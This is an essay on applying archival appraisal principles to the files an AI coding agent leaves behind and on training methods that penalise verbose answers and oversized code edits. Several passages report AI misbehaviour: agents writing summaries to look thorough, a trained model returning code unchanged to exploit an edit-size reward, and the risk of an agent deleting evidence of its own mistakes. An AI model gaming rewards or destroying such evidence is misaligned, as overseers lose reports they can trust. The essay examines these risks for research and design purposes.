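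An office should have authority to destroy records before it does so, and it should write down what it destroyed, when and under which rule. Otherwise outsiders can't tell routine disposal from concealment. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, a US case from 1980, individuals and organizations challenged the FBI's destruction of its files. Some of the organizations said they would lose raw material for research, though the court considered it unsettled whether that gave them a right to sue. According to Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt, the judges on the later appeal, the lower court had stopped the FBI from disposing of records and told the FBI and the National Archives to develop a detailed retention plan and disposal schedules together.

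Written reasons also help the people who later use the archive. Yun and Weber point out that researchers need to know what did not reach the archive and why the papers they are reading did. Otherwise, they may take a gap in the files as a sign that nothing happened.

Archivists can also revisit earlier decisions to keep records, a practice they call reappraisal. Leonard Rapport, of the US National Archives, argued in 1981 that archives should not exempt records from review merely because somebody once accepted them. A better copy may have turned up elsewhere, or decades may have passed without anyone opening the boxes. Jenkinson's objection is especially strong here, because a later archivist would be reshaping a collection that earlier users had relied on. Each generation may also discard what happens to be out of fashion. Yun and Weber nevertheless report that systematic reappraisal projects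 are becoming more common.

### Irreversible losses and the cost of keeping everything

Archivists can reverse a decision to keep a record by reappraising it later, but destruction is permanent. In *The 1958 Public Record Act and its aftermath*, Rock describes how this affected a team of historians writing about the reform of British criminal justice, including the creation of the crown court and the Crown Prosecution Service. When the team began checking which government files still existed, it soon found that many had been thrown away. The team also used interviews, published works and private papers, but a participant's recollection decades later cannot fully replace a note written at the time.

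Schellenberg quotes the historian Justin Smith's remark that one investigator's "rubbish" may be precious to another, but also observes that a scholar with a little ingenuity can find a reason to keep almost any record. A possible future use is therefore a reason to hesitate before destroying a record, but if it were enough to justify keeping one, archivists could discard almost nothing.

Another criticism is that selection favors the powerful. In Schellenberg's scheme, as Tschan explains, evidential value tends to rise with an office's position in the hierarchy, so a minister's papers outrank a local clerk's. People outside the government appear mainly as cases in its files. Yun and Weber reject the older belief that archivists are neutral and say that class, race, gender and political identity can affect how archivists judge value. They ask archivists to recognize these influences and to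 document people who lacked the power to get their lives recorded. Eastwood is equally skeptical of choosing creators by their importance and of reversing the ranking to favor the powerless, because both start from a fixed idea of whose records matter.

Leaving the choice to the creators, as Jenkinson wanted, would not remove this bias, because wealthy and well-organized bodies can produce and store more records than other people can. Keeping everything would avoid adding the archivist's preferences to the creators', but it would cause other problems. *Disposition of Federal Records*, a US government handbook, warns that unnecessary records get in the way of an office's work and are expensive to maintain. Schellenberg feared that insignificant papers would "literally submerge" the valuable ones. Cox, in *The Documentation Strategy and Archival Appraisal Principles*, states as a general principle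 that the sheer quantity of recorded information reduces its continuing value. He cites Norton, who thought that even historians recognized that working through everything a government produced would be impractical.

Cheap digital storage and full-text search have weakened this argument since the 1950s. A researcher can now search a million pages without opening a box. But a search may return ten versions of the same policy, and the researcher still has to find out which was in force. Somebody also has to describe the records, protect private information and move the files to new formats as old ones become unreadable. Yun and Weber conclude that archives lack the space to keep most records, whether paper or digital.

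Refusing to select also doesn't guarantee that everything survives. German bombing in the Second World War destroyed much of the First World War material that had prompted Jenkinson's book. Cox also cites the historian Daniel Boorstin, who observed that the most widely used documents are the most likely to disappear. If Boorstin is right, an archive that leaves survival to chance will tend to lose the papers people needed most.

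## Applying archival criteria to an assistant's output

Archivists developed their criteria for papers that offices had already produced. Applying these criteria to an AI assistant's output requires turning them into questions that a developer or the assistant can answer about a single artifact. National archives have done part of this work by advising government offices on which AI outputs to keep. Their advice mostly concerns chatbots that draft documents, so extending it to a coding agent's files is an inference.

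### Official guidance on AI outputs as records

The most detailed US advice is NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to federal agencies on August 21, 2026. Under US law, material that an agency makes or receives is a federal record only if it is worth preserving, either as evidence of what the agency did or for the information in it. Using an AI tool does not by itself create a record, because the output's status depends on what happens to it afterwards, such as whether staff rely on it for a decision, share it with colleagues or add it to an agency system.

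In one of NARA's scenarios, an employee asks an AI tool about possible topics for a white paper and saves the log in case she needs it later. She then changes the focus of the paper and never uses or shares the answers. The answers are probably not records, in which case the agency can delete them without an approved schedule. In another scenario, a security department saves a log of an employee's AI use and bases an investigation on it, which makes the log a record.

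Even when AI output is a record, an agency may not have to keep it for long. NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers two short-lived types, neither of which includes evidence of a decision. Agencies generally need transitory records for less than 180 days and can destroy them as soon as the need ends. Intermediary records exist only to help create another record, and agencies can destroy them once the final record exists and they no longer need the intermediary one. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives rough calculations and minor drafts as examples of intermediary records, but excludes early versions with comments that explain a decision the final version leaves unexplained. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022) replaces "no longer needed" with a firm limit, requiring staff to destroy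 transitory records within 180 days.

The National Archives of Australia, in *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, assumes instead that all AI-generated content an agency creates or receives is a government record. The result is similar in practice, because agencies may destroy low-value drafts and outputs made only for reference. For example, they can delete an AI transcript of a routine meeting once they accept and file the formal minutes. The requirements become stricter as people rely more on the output. If an AI tool's text becomes the final document with little human review, the agency generally has to keep it, and may also have to keep the prompt. The New Zealand Government similarly advises that offices may need to keep an AI draft if it contributed meaningfully to the final version.

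Other advice calls for more documentation. Public Record Office Victoria recommends that offices using AI document the code, the environment and the "intermediate logic" as well as the final decision. For AI agents, it wants records that can show whether an action was lawful, authorized and based on accurate information. RIMPA (2025), a professional body for records managers, recommends that archives document the methods, tools and people involved in their use of AI throughout a system's life. This much documentation makes sense when an AI system's decision affects someone who may want to challenge it, but it would be excessive for most small software repairs.

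Most research connecting archives and AI does not apply archival criteria to an assistant's output. The appraisal studies reviewed in *AI in Archival Science* (2024) are about using AI to help archivists, for instance by identifying significant emails. *Trusted Data Forever* (2022) discusses what AI would look like if archival principles informed its development, but the project it describes is about tools for archives. The University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) summarizes work by Frances Corry, who shows that archival ideas already influence how AI researchers document their datasets. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) is closer to the problem of surplus files. It found that researchers have paid less attention to deciding which observations are worth keeping than to any other step in an agent's memory.

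### Six questions for each artifact

A developer could adapt NARA's questions about records to an assistant's artifacts, as the table does. In *Common Appraisal Questions*, NARA asks agencies what function their records support, who uses them, whether other records document the same activity, and the age of the oldest file anyone has needed to consult. In another list, NARA asks whether the information is unique, whether the records document decisions that set precedents, and what long-term maintenance will cost.

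| Question | A good reason to create or keep the artifact |
|---|---|
| What function does it serve? | It completes part of the task or supports specific later work. |
| Who will use it, and when? | A particular reader will need it on a particular occasion, such as the next change to this function. |
| Does the same information exist elsewhere? | The code, tests, change history and reply contain no version that is as complete and easy to use. |
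| Is it evidence of a decision that nobody could reconstruct? | It gives a reason or an observation that the finished code does not reveal. |
| What does it cost to read and maintain? | It is likely to save more time than it takes up. |
| When does it expire? | Someone can name a date or event, or explain why it has none. |

An agent can answer the third question by searching the project, but the second requires a forecast. Almost any file might help somebody someday, so "future developers" is too vague an answer. The age of the oldest file anyone has consulted would help answer the last question. If a team has never opened a work summary more than two weeks old, it has little reason to keep summaries longer than that.

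Unlike an archive, a software team can estimate both value and cost roughly in working time. An artifact is worth keeping if

p × R > n × c

A piece of output is worth keeping if p × R > n × c, where p is the chance that someone will need it, R is the time they would lose without it, n is the number of people who will come across it, and c is the time each of them spends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 5% chance of needing a summary file and would take 30 minutes to get the same information from the code. The expected saving is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes. If ten people each take a minute to read the file, they spend 10 minutes in total, so it is not worth keeping. A sentence explaining an otherwise unrecoverable decision might save eight hours. At the same 5% chance, the expected saving is 24 minutes, and if the sentence takes five seconds to read, ten readers spend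 less than a minute on it in total.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to update the artifact and the harm if a reader trusts it after it has gone out of date. Both make long explanatory files less attractive.

Schellenberg warned archivists not to judge records piecemeal, and the same applies to an agent's files. If two files contain the same explanation, each is redundant as long as the other exists. Someone who judges them separately could discard both, so the first step is to decide which is the official copy.

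### Four possible outcomes

The answers lead to one of four decisions, a scheme inferred from archival practice rather than taken from any archive's guidance.

- **Do not create** the artifact if it has no clear function or would duplicate something equally usable.
- **Say it in the reply only** if the user needs the information now but nobody is likely to need it later.
- **Keep it until a stated date or event** if it has a later use that will end.
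- **Keep it permanently** if its use has no foreseeable end.

Retention schedules already use the last two outcomes. The second has no close archival equivalent, because archivists usually regret it when officials settle something in conversation and leave no record. The second outcome therefore suits an explanation of what the agent just did, but not a reason that a later developer will need.

In a software project, keeping a file "permanently" means keeping it for as long as the project and its change history exist. Few explanatory files should be kept that long. NARA reports that the vast majority of federal records don't meet its criteria for archival value.

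### Seven artifacts from one bug fix

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but its program charges for shipping on orders of exactly $50. The owner asks an agent to fix this. The agent changes "total > 50" to "total >= 50" and leaves six other artifacts behind. The project uses version control, which stores every saved version of its files.

| Artifact | Decision | Main reason |
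|---|---|---|
| One-line change | Keep permanently | It is the fix the owner asked for. |
| Regression test for a $50 order | Keep until the shop changes its shipping rule | It fails if the bug returns. |
| Summary file of 60 lines | Say in the reply only | The change and the test already contain almost all of it. |
| Backup copy of the old file | Do not create | Version control has the old version. |
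| Scratch script that tries several order totals | Keep until the fix passes its tests, then delete | The regression test replaces it. |
| Helper module for comparing prices | Do not create | Nothing in the program uses it. |
| Changelog entry | Keep permanently | Customers of the software can see which release fixed the bug. |

If the shop later raises the threshold to $60, a developer will replace the changed line, but the change history will still show when and how the bug was fixed.

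The summary file needs more care than the table suggests. Suppose the shop's website offers free shipping on orders "over $50", and the owner told the agent in the chat that this wording was a mistake. The code doesn't show this, so a later developer who reads the website might change the line back. The summary's sentence about the mistake therefore passes the fourth question, though the other 59 lines fail it. The agent should put that sentence in the message that version control stores with the change, much as OMB staff moved official passages out of private letters, and explain the fix to the owner in two sentences in the reply.

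The backup copy is unnecessary only if version control has the old version. If the owner had edited the file that morning without saving the edits to version control, only the backup would protect those edits, and the agent should keep it until someone saves them there.

The scratch script resembles NARA's intermediary records because its only purpose was to help produce the fix and the test. The agent wrote the helper module, by contrast, for future price comparisons that nobody had planned. A developer can confirm that the program doesn't need the module by deleting it and rerunning the tests, as Goel and colleagues did with pieces of code. The tests can't rule out that the owner plans to use the module next month, but an agent could write it then.

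The changelog entry partly repeats the commit message, but it should stay because it serves different readers, who want to know what changed in a release and may not have access to the code. If the project has no changelog, the agent should not start one for a single bug.

### Two artifacts on which appraisers could differ

Some developers would reject the regression test. If the project already has a test with a list of order totals, they might point out that adding $50 to the list takes one line, whereas a new test file needs its own upkeep. If the project has no tests, the owner would also have to maintain the software that runs the new one. A developer who expects to change the shipping code often might still want a separate test with a clear name. The two developers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the owner's wish for a small change outweighs a later developer's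 convenience.

Whether to keep the scratch script depends on what the program does. Suppose the same one-line change determined who qualifies for a public benefit. The script and its results would show which incomes the agent checked before it changed a rule that affects people. An archivist following Victoria's advice would probably keep them. One following NARA's schedule could delete the script as a rough calculation if the regression test already records the same checks, or keep it as evidence of a decision if it doesn't.

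Institutions differ on how long to keep source code. UC Santa Cruz's *Summary of ITS Records Retention Periods* (2014) lists source code and test scripts from the university's own systems as records of enduring historical value. Ontario Tech University destroys source code two years after retiring a system and moving its data elsewhere, and the Missouri Secretary of State sets a limit of three years from the end of the year in which an office retires the system. NARA's *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019) generally allows agencies to destroy source code after five years, or to keep it longer if they need it. The schedules can differ without any of them being wrong, since a university may want to preserve the history of its own software while a state office wants only to maintain it.

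### Deciding before a file exists

An archivist traditionally chooses among papers that already exist, but an assistant can decide not to write a file. The difference is smaller in records management, which deals with records while offices still use them. According to KVAN (2018), the Dutch archivists' association, Australian archivists developed "proactive appraisal" in the 1970s and 1980s because government agencies were reorganizing often and producing many records. An Australian standard then defined appraisal as evaluating an organization's activities to decide which records it needs to capture and how long to keep them.

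Later guidance takes the same approach. Archives New Zealand's *Te arohaehae* includes deciding what records to create in its definition of appraisal. ISO (2016) calls for repeated analysis of an organization's work to identify the records it needs to create, and uses "appraisal" for this analysis. The British committee that adopted the standard was less comfortable with this use of the word, and BSI notes in *BS ISO 15489-1* (2016) that British practice could call the same work analysis.

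So there is good precedent for asking these questions before an agent writes anything. But records managers mostly use them to ensure that an office creates enough evidence of its work. An assistant that overproduces also needs a limit on how much it writes, and the proactive tradition offers less guidance on that.

ISO defines destruction as eliminating a record "beyond any possible reconstruction." By that definition, deleting a file does not destroy it if version control has a copy. If an agent never writes a summary of a change, another agent can usually produce one later from the code. Archivists' caution about permanent loss therefore applies less to most of an agent's explanations than to paper records.

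It applies fully to information that nobody can produce again, such as the owner's remark about the website or an error message from an outside payment service that failed once during testing and then recovered. An assistant that is unsure whether to keep such information should lean toward keeping it, in the shortest usable form.

### Files written to inform or impress

Jenkinson argued that records are impartial because they are by-products of work. *The Paper Chase* similarly describes an office's registers, letters and cash books as part of how the office operates.

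When an agent repairs software, its command log and test results are by-products of the work, whereas a summary file is an account written for a reader. The agent may also have written the summary partly to look thorough, if training has rewarded that appearance, although researchers have not established this for files. If the agent writes in the summary that all tests passed, the output of the program that ran them is better evidence.

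Explanatory documents can still have value. Human officials also write reports and minutes for readers, and archivists keep some of them. ISO also accepts that systems an organization routinely uses in its work can produce reliable records, if they do so at the time of the event or soon after. An agent's summary meets the timing condition, but a reliable record must also be a full and accurate account, and writing the summary promptly doesn't guarantee that.

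An agent's description of its own work should therefore seldom replace the underlying evidence. If only some records can be kept, there is stronger reason to keep the test results and the change itself than the report about them. The National Archives of Australia advises agencies to mark unreviewed transcripts as AI-generated and unconfirmed, which is a useful model for summaries that become the official account.

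### Who should appraise the output

The dispute between Jenkinson and Schellenberg over whether creators should appraise their own records applies to agents too. An agent has the most complete information about what it tried and why, but may have little about who will work on the project next year. It also chose to write the files, so the same model may approve them when it reviews them.

The user could decide instead. The National Archives of Australia makes the person using an AI assistant responsible for reviewing what it creates. *Always-On Agents* describes a system by Huang and colleagues that displays an agent's memories as objects that the user can edit, share or delete. But asking the shop's owner to judge seven artifacts after a one-line fix would bring back much of the work that restraint is supposed to remove.

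A retention schedule is a compromise. The team decides once how to treat each type of artifact, the agent applies the rules, and the user sees only the cases the rules don't cover. For example, a team could ban backup copies of files already in version control and have agents delete scratch scripts once the tests pass.

The weak point is deciding which type an artifact belongs to. Under *General Records Schedule 3.1*, agencies keep deployment guides until five years after they replace or stop using the system described. One of the unrequested files in the forum complaints was also a deployment guide. An agent that classified it by title would keep a file that nobody had requested or checked. The Government of British Columbia's *Information System Development & Changes* avoids part of this problem by separating final documentation from working project files, which staff can destroy because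 the province keeps the important documentation elsewhere. A software team could similarly require a person to approve a guide before it counts as official documentation. In its *Appraisal Policy of the National Archives* (2007), NARA cautions that appraisal "is not a rote exercise", so people would still need to review the rules themselves.

An agent allowed to delete its own files may also destroy evidence of what it did wrong, a risk Jenkinson's critics would recognize. A scratch script, for example, may show that the agent skipped a test or misread a result. The team could guard against this by logging the agent's commands and file changes outside the project, in a file the agent can't edit. Developers would not have to read the log during ordinary work, but it would be available for an investigation, as in NARA's scenario.

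The log could also list what the agent deleted. The UK government requires its offices to record why they keep or dispose of information. An agent can log each deletion and rely on the schedule for the reason. Creating a new file to explain each deletion would bring back the clutter.

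## Rewarding restraint in training

A retention schedule works only if somebody writes it and the agent follows it. Training could make restraint the default instead. Developers can change the reward reinforcement learning maximizes or the examples the model imitates. For prose, most work has tried to correct reward models that score long answers too highly. For code, several teams have penalized unnecessary edits.

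### Correcting the reward model

FiMi-RM corrects a reward model by making its scores uncorrelated with a prediction based on length. ODIN, a 2024 method that later studies use as a baseline, has a similar aim. It gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to track length and the other to be independent of it, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) change the training pairs instead. They had GPT-4o-mini edit answers either to change the length while keeping the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, or to change the content while keeping the length, for example by removing details.

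Suppose a reward model scores a 200-word answer about resetting a router above a 60-word answer. An editor then cuts the long answer to 60 words and keeps all its instructions. If the original 60-word answer now scores higher, the long one probably scored well because of its length. Kim and colleagues called a pair biased when more than half of such edits reversed the reward model's ranking, which happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. They selected only pairs where the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the share in ordinary data is probably lower.

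For each biased pair, they then trained the reward model to score the original losing answer higher than the shortened version of the winner. They also added pairs in which an answer beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content.

A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote answers 45% shorter after training with the corrected reward model than after training with the ordinary one. Its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 28% to 33%, or from 19% to 37% after adjustment for length. A version of ODIN built on the same base model cut length by half, but its unadjusted win rate was 11%.

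The corrected reward model was not much better at recognizing quality. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, it was right 50.6% of the time, up from 48.6% before the correction, and both figures are close to chance. On pairs where people had chosen a much shorter answer, its agreement with them rose from 25% to 49%. The correction seems to have removed a preference for length without adding much ability to judge content. This may be partly because the new training labels came from a reward model's judgments at equal length rather than from people.

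In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the request has little effect on which answer ordinary reward models choose. When they replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, the models still chose the same answer in more than 85% of cases. The models also did no better than chance at identifying which of two answers obeyed a stated length limit.

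Their remedy is to compare one answer under two prompts. Suppose people preferred a 120-word explanation of photosynthesis to a 40-word one. The reward model learns from two comparisons:

- The 120-word answer should score higher for "Explain photosynthesis" than for "Explain photosynthesis in 50 words or less."
- The 40-word answer should score higher for the request with the limit than for the request without it.

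Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the reward model can't decide by the answer's length alone and has to check that length against the request. Training needs both kinds of comparison, because with only the first kind the model could learn to lower the score whenever a prompt contains a limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy fell to about the level of an ordinary reward model or below it.

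The reward models were tested on pairs of answers that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base, accuracy was 59% for the ordinary reward model, 68% for ODIN and 73% for the new method. A small language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers less than half as long as one trained with the ordinary reward model. It also beat the comparison model more often (49% against 40%).

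### Letting the request decide how much length counts

Most users don't state a word limit, so the reward model has to infer how much detail they want. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, split the score into three learned parts:

score = quality + weight × length score

The weight depends only on the prompt. As an invented example, suppose a long answer has a length score of 2. If the prompt is a question about a capital city and the weight is 0.1, length adds 0.2 to the overall score. If the prompt asks for a tutorial and the weight is 0.8, length adds 1.6.

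Bu and colleagues compared this method with ODIN and with balancing the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. They split their test pairs into length-sensitive pairs, where length is supposed to matter to the user, and length-neutral pairs. The last column gives the average length of answers from a language model trained with each reward model.

| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Answer length (ordinary = 100) |
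|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 100 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 79 |
| Weight set by the prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 87 |

Balancing and ODIN overcorrected, reducing errors where length should not matter but making more than twice as many where it should. With GPT-4o as judge, answers from the prompt-weighted method beat those from the ordinary method 37% of the time and lost 28% of the time. Answers from balanced data won 25% of the time and lost 45%. Balancing had improved answers in Singhal and colleagues' experiment on Stack, so its effect evidently depends on the data.

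However, the team sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without independently assessing what each question needed. If raters chose a long answer only because it looked thorough, the pair could count as one where length matters. The method may therefore restore some of the bias along with the legitimate preference.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower goal, that verbosity should never lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. It tests reward models on mathematics questions, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. Its correction finds and removes the signal for length inside the reward model, reportedly without lowering accuracy. This goal does not require deciding how much detail people want, but it applies only where answers are clearly right or wrong.

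The measure used also affects which correction looks best. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the highest length-controlled win rate for its own method, while a rival method had a higher raw win rate. A developer who chooses models by raw win rate could discard the correction that worked best against verbosity.

### Charging for unnecessary edits

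Tests can show whether a code repair works, so a developer can reward a model for passing them and subtract a penalty based on the size of the edit. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, first measured what happens without that penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A "precise" repair passes the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix.

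| Training | Verilog: passed | Verilog: precise | Python: passed | Python: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.4% | 36.7% | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Reward for passing tests | 68.4% | 8.5% | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Reward with a charge for edits | 68.7% | 68.1% | 91.2% | 81.6% |

After training that rewarded only passing tests, the model fixed more bugs but made much larger edits than the same model had before, so the training caused the change. This is direct evidence that test-based rewards can increase over-editing, at least in a small model that rewrites short programs. It does not show that these rewards also lead models to create unrequested files.

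Ke and colleagues have the model attempt each repair several times. A failed attempt gets a reward of 0, and a successful one gets:

reward = 1 − β × S((edit size − average) / standard deviation)

The average and standard deviation cover the successful attempts at the same bug. S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, a repair one standard deviation larger than average gets a reward of 0.963, and one that is one standard deviation smaller gets 0.987. The gap is small, but GRPO compares attempts within a group, so when all of them pass, edit size alone determines which ones training encourages.

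The penalty applies only when the share of attempts that pass reaches a threshold, which was 80% in the best setting, so the model can learn to fix hard bugs in any way that works. In the Python tests, removing the threshold hardly changed the results, but raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and the share of precise repairs from 81.6% to 77.9%. The method does not need a reference fix during training, so developers could apply it to bugs that nobody has yet repaired.

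Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, studied requested changes to functions that other language models had written. Four open-weight models usually made larger edits to one another's code than to their own. The team trained one of them, Olmo3 7B, with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = similarity × test score

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size / developer's edit size)

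Edit size is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). An edit as large as the developer's gets a similarity of 0.75, and one that changes twice as many characters and lines gets about 0.43. The test score is 0.2 if the program builds, plus up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behavior. The reward is the similarity multiplied by the test score, so an edit that stops the program from building gets nothing, however small it is.

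After training, edits were less than half their previous size on a normalized measure. They were also smaller on the tasks that both versions of the model completed, so the reduction did not come only from failed attempts. On code by Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that passed every test rose from 12% to 21%. It also rose on code by the other three models, but fell from 24% to 20% on Olmo3 7B's own code.

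In about 20% of cases, the trained model returned the function unchanged. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it does this when it doesn't know how to make the change. The reward makes this worthwhile. An unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests gets a test score of 0.6 and a similarity of almost 1, for a total reward of about 0.6. A fully correct edit gets less than that if its size is more than about twice the developer's. Size is measured as characters multiplied by lines, so an edit with roughly 42% more of each than the developer's is already twice the size.

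The trained model also tended to miss small but necessary changes. In one task, it had to replace one error type with another throughout a function. The original model did so, but the trained one kept the old type and made an unrelated change. Penalizing edits can therefore reduce necessary changes as well as unnecessary ones.

### Learning from examples or from rewards

Developers can also use examples to teach models to make small edits. Ordinary training on pairs of broken and repaired programs gives every token of the repaired version the same weight, although most are copied from the broken one. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lines up the two versions and gives more weight to the tokens that stay the same, so training penalizes the model more for altering code it should have left alone.

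In one of their examples, a loop stops early because it contains "break" where it should have "continue." A model with ordinary training fixed the word but added an unnecessary check for empty values, whereas the PAFT model changed only the word. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, PAFT repaired 10.1% of the bugs with one small model, compared with 5.9% for a preference-based method. PAFT's median edit distance was also smaller, at 42 compared with 61. Yang and colleagues caution that the extra weight on copied code does not explain the whole gain. PAFT also trains on the prompt text and presents small repairs before large ones.

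Zhu and colleagues compared learning from examples with learning from rewards. They planted one to ten bugs in each training program and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in four ways. One version imitated the exact minimal fixes, and another imitated the three smallest of the model's own passing repairs. A third used DPO to learn to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest, and the fourth used reinforcement learning. The table shows how each version did on the kinds of bugs it was trained on and on new kinds. The final column is the change, in percentage points, on a general programming test.

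| Training | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new kinds of bugs | Excess edit distance, new kinds | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Smallest passing repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model trained to imitate exact fixes repaired nearly all the familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new kinds. Its excess was low, but this was measured only on successful repairs. The model trained with reinforcement learning repaired almost as many new kinds of bugs as the one trained with DPO, with about half the excess. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that did not weaken general programming ability.

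The reinforcement learning reward was 0.1 minus the excess for a repair that passed, and −0.2 for one that failed. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure. Even so, a reward for correctness alone produced fewer passing repairs (73.5%), with an excess of 0.189. It helps explain this result that every planted bug had a tiny correct fix, so the model never had to choose between a small edit and a correct one, as it might when adding a feature.

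On real Java bugs, reinforcement learning cut the 4-billion-parameter model's excess editing from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. The tendency to make smaller edits carried over to another language, but the model solved too few of these bugs to show whether the training would make larger repairs worse.

### Removing unneeded code from the examples

Another proposal is to remove unneeded code from training examples before the model imitates them. Goel and colleagues found such code in patches written by developers as well as by agents.

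Their removal test suggests a procedure in which a program would undo one piece of a patch, rerun the tests, leave the piece out if they still passed, and continue with the smaller patch. Because the program would work from the reduced patch each time, it would keep one of two pieces that perform the same check.

Zhu and colleagues ran the closest experiment, training on the smallest passing repairs. They chose among complete repairs and didn't trim any. This training left about twice as much excess as reinforcement learning did. DatologyAI's concise training examples also shortened a model's answers to questions about images. Both results suggest that models learn from examples how much to write, but neither shows the effect of training on trimmed code.

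Goel and colleagues found that some code that looks unneeded handles cases the tests miss. If patches were trimmed by tests alone, a model that imitated them might learn to leave out such code. The procedure would also delete most of the tests that agents write, since removing a test rarely makes another one fail. A safer version would keep the tests and remove code only if the program's behavior stayed the same or became closer to that of the developer's version.

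### How much correctness a penalty can cost

A simple reward shows how a charge for excess trades against correctness:

R = pass × (1 − λ × excess)

Pass is 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the strength of the charge. Suppose a model can make a small edit that works 80% of the time, with an excess of 0.05, or a large edit that works 90% of the time, with an excess of 0.30. At λ = 0.2, the average rewards are:

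- **Small edit:** 0.80 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.792
- **Large edit:** 0.90 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.846

Training would favor the large edit despite the charge. The table shows other strengths.

| λ | Small edit | Large edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.792 | 0.846 |
| About 0.43 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.630 |

The two edits earn equal reward when 0.80 − 0.04λ = 0.90 − 0.27λ, which gives λ = 0.10 / 0.23, or about 0.43. Above that value, training favors the small edit, even though it fails ten more times in every hundred repairs. That might suit a team whose tests catch every failure and whose reviewers are overloaded, but it would be a bad tradeoff if failures reached users.

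The break-even λ depends on how much the extra code helps. If fallback checks raise the pass rate only from 70% to 72%, with the same excesses of 0.05 and 0.30, the two edits score equally at λ of about 0.11. If the extra code does not improve the pass rate, any positive λ favors leaving it out. A small λ is therefore enough to discourage pure padding, while a larger one starts to favor smaller edits that are less likely to be correct.

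Capping the penalty for larger edits can keep a model from giving up too much correctness to make a smaller edit. In Ke and colleagues' reward, a successful repair never loses more than β. With β = 0.05, the large edit in the example would average at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, while the small one could not exceed 0.80. With β = 0.25, the large edit's average could fall to 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the small edit might average more. That fits the lower pass rate they found with the stronger penalty, although their experiment did not test this explanation.

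These calculations also assume that the tests can identify a correct repair. If the tests miss a case, the code that handles it counts only as excess, so even a small penalty would encourage the model to omit that code.

### A reward based on appraisal

Rewards based on size can't distinguish a useful test from a redundant summary of the same length. A developer could instead have a judge, probably another AI model, score each artifact on three of the appraisal questions: what function it serves, whether the project already contains the same information, and who is likely to use it. This proposal is inferred from archival practice, and none of the training experiments described here tests it.

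The judge would see the user's request and the project before and after the agent's work. It could check for duplicates by searching the project and test whether code serves a purpose by removing it. To predict whether a file will be used from past use, as Eastwood proposed for archives, it would need records of which types of files people and agents later opened.

The reward could be:

R = pass × (1 − c × (unneeded artifacts + missing artifacts))

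Suppose c is 0.02 and three agents fix the free-shipping bug. The first leaves all seven artifacts, and the judge counts four as unneeded: the summary file, the backup copy, the helper module and the scratch script that the agent should have deleted. Its reward is 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.92. The second leaves only the one-line change. The judge counts the regression test and the changelog entry as missing, so its reward is 0.96. The third leaves the change, the test and the changelog entry, and its reward is 1.

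Without the penalty for missing artifacts, the second agent would also get 1, and training would not reward keeping useful tests. The total penalty should also have a limit, so that a cluttered repair that works always scores well above one that fails.

Appraisers can disagree about whether the regression test is needed, and if one judge always counts a separate test file as unneeded, the model will learn that judge's preference. A developer could have several judges appraise each artifact and penalize the model only for those they agree are unneeded.

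Another obstacle is the number of appraisals that training would require. Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 repairs of each program during reinforcement learning. If each repair included seven artifacts, a judge would make 112 appraisals for a single bug. Fixed rules could handle clear cases, such as backup copies of files already in version control, and the judge could skip repairs that fail their tests.

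### How a model could game the appraisal

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, including behavior that exploits a weakness in the judge. CROCODIL measured one example, in which functions that needed work were left unchanged under a penalty for size. The other ways of gaming an appraisal described here are inferences.

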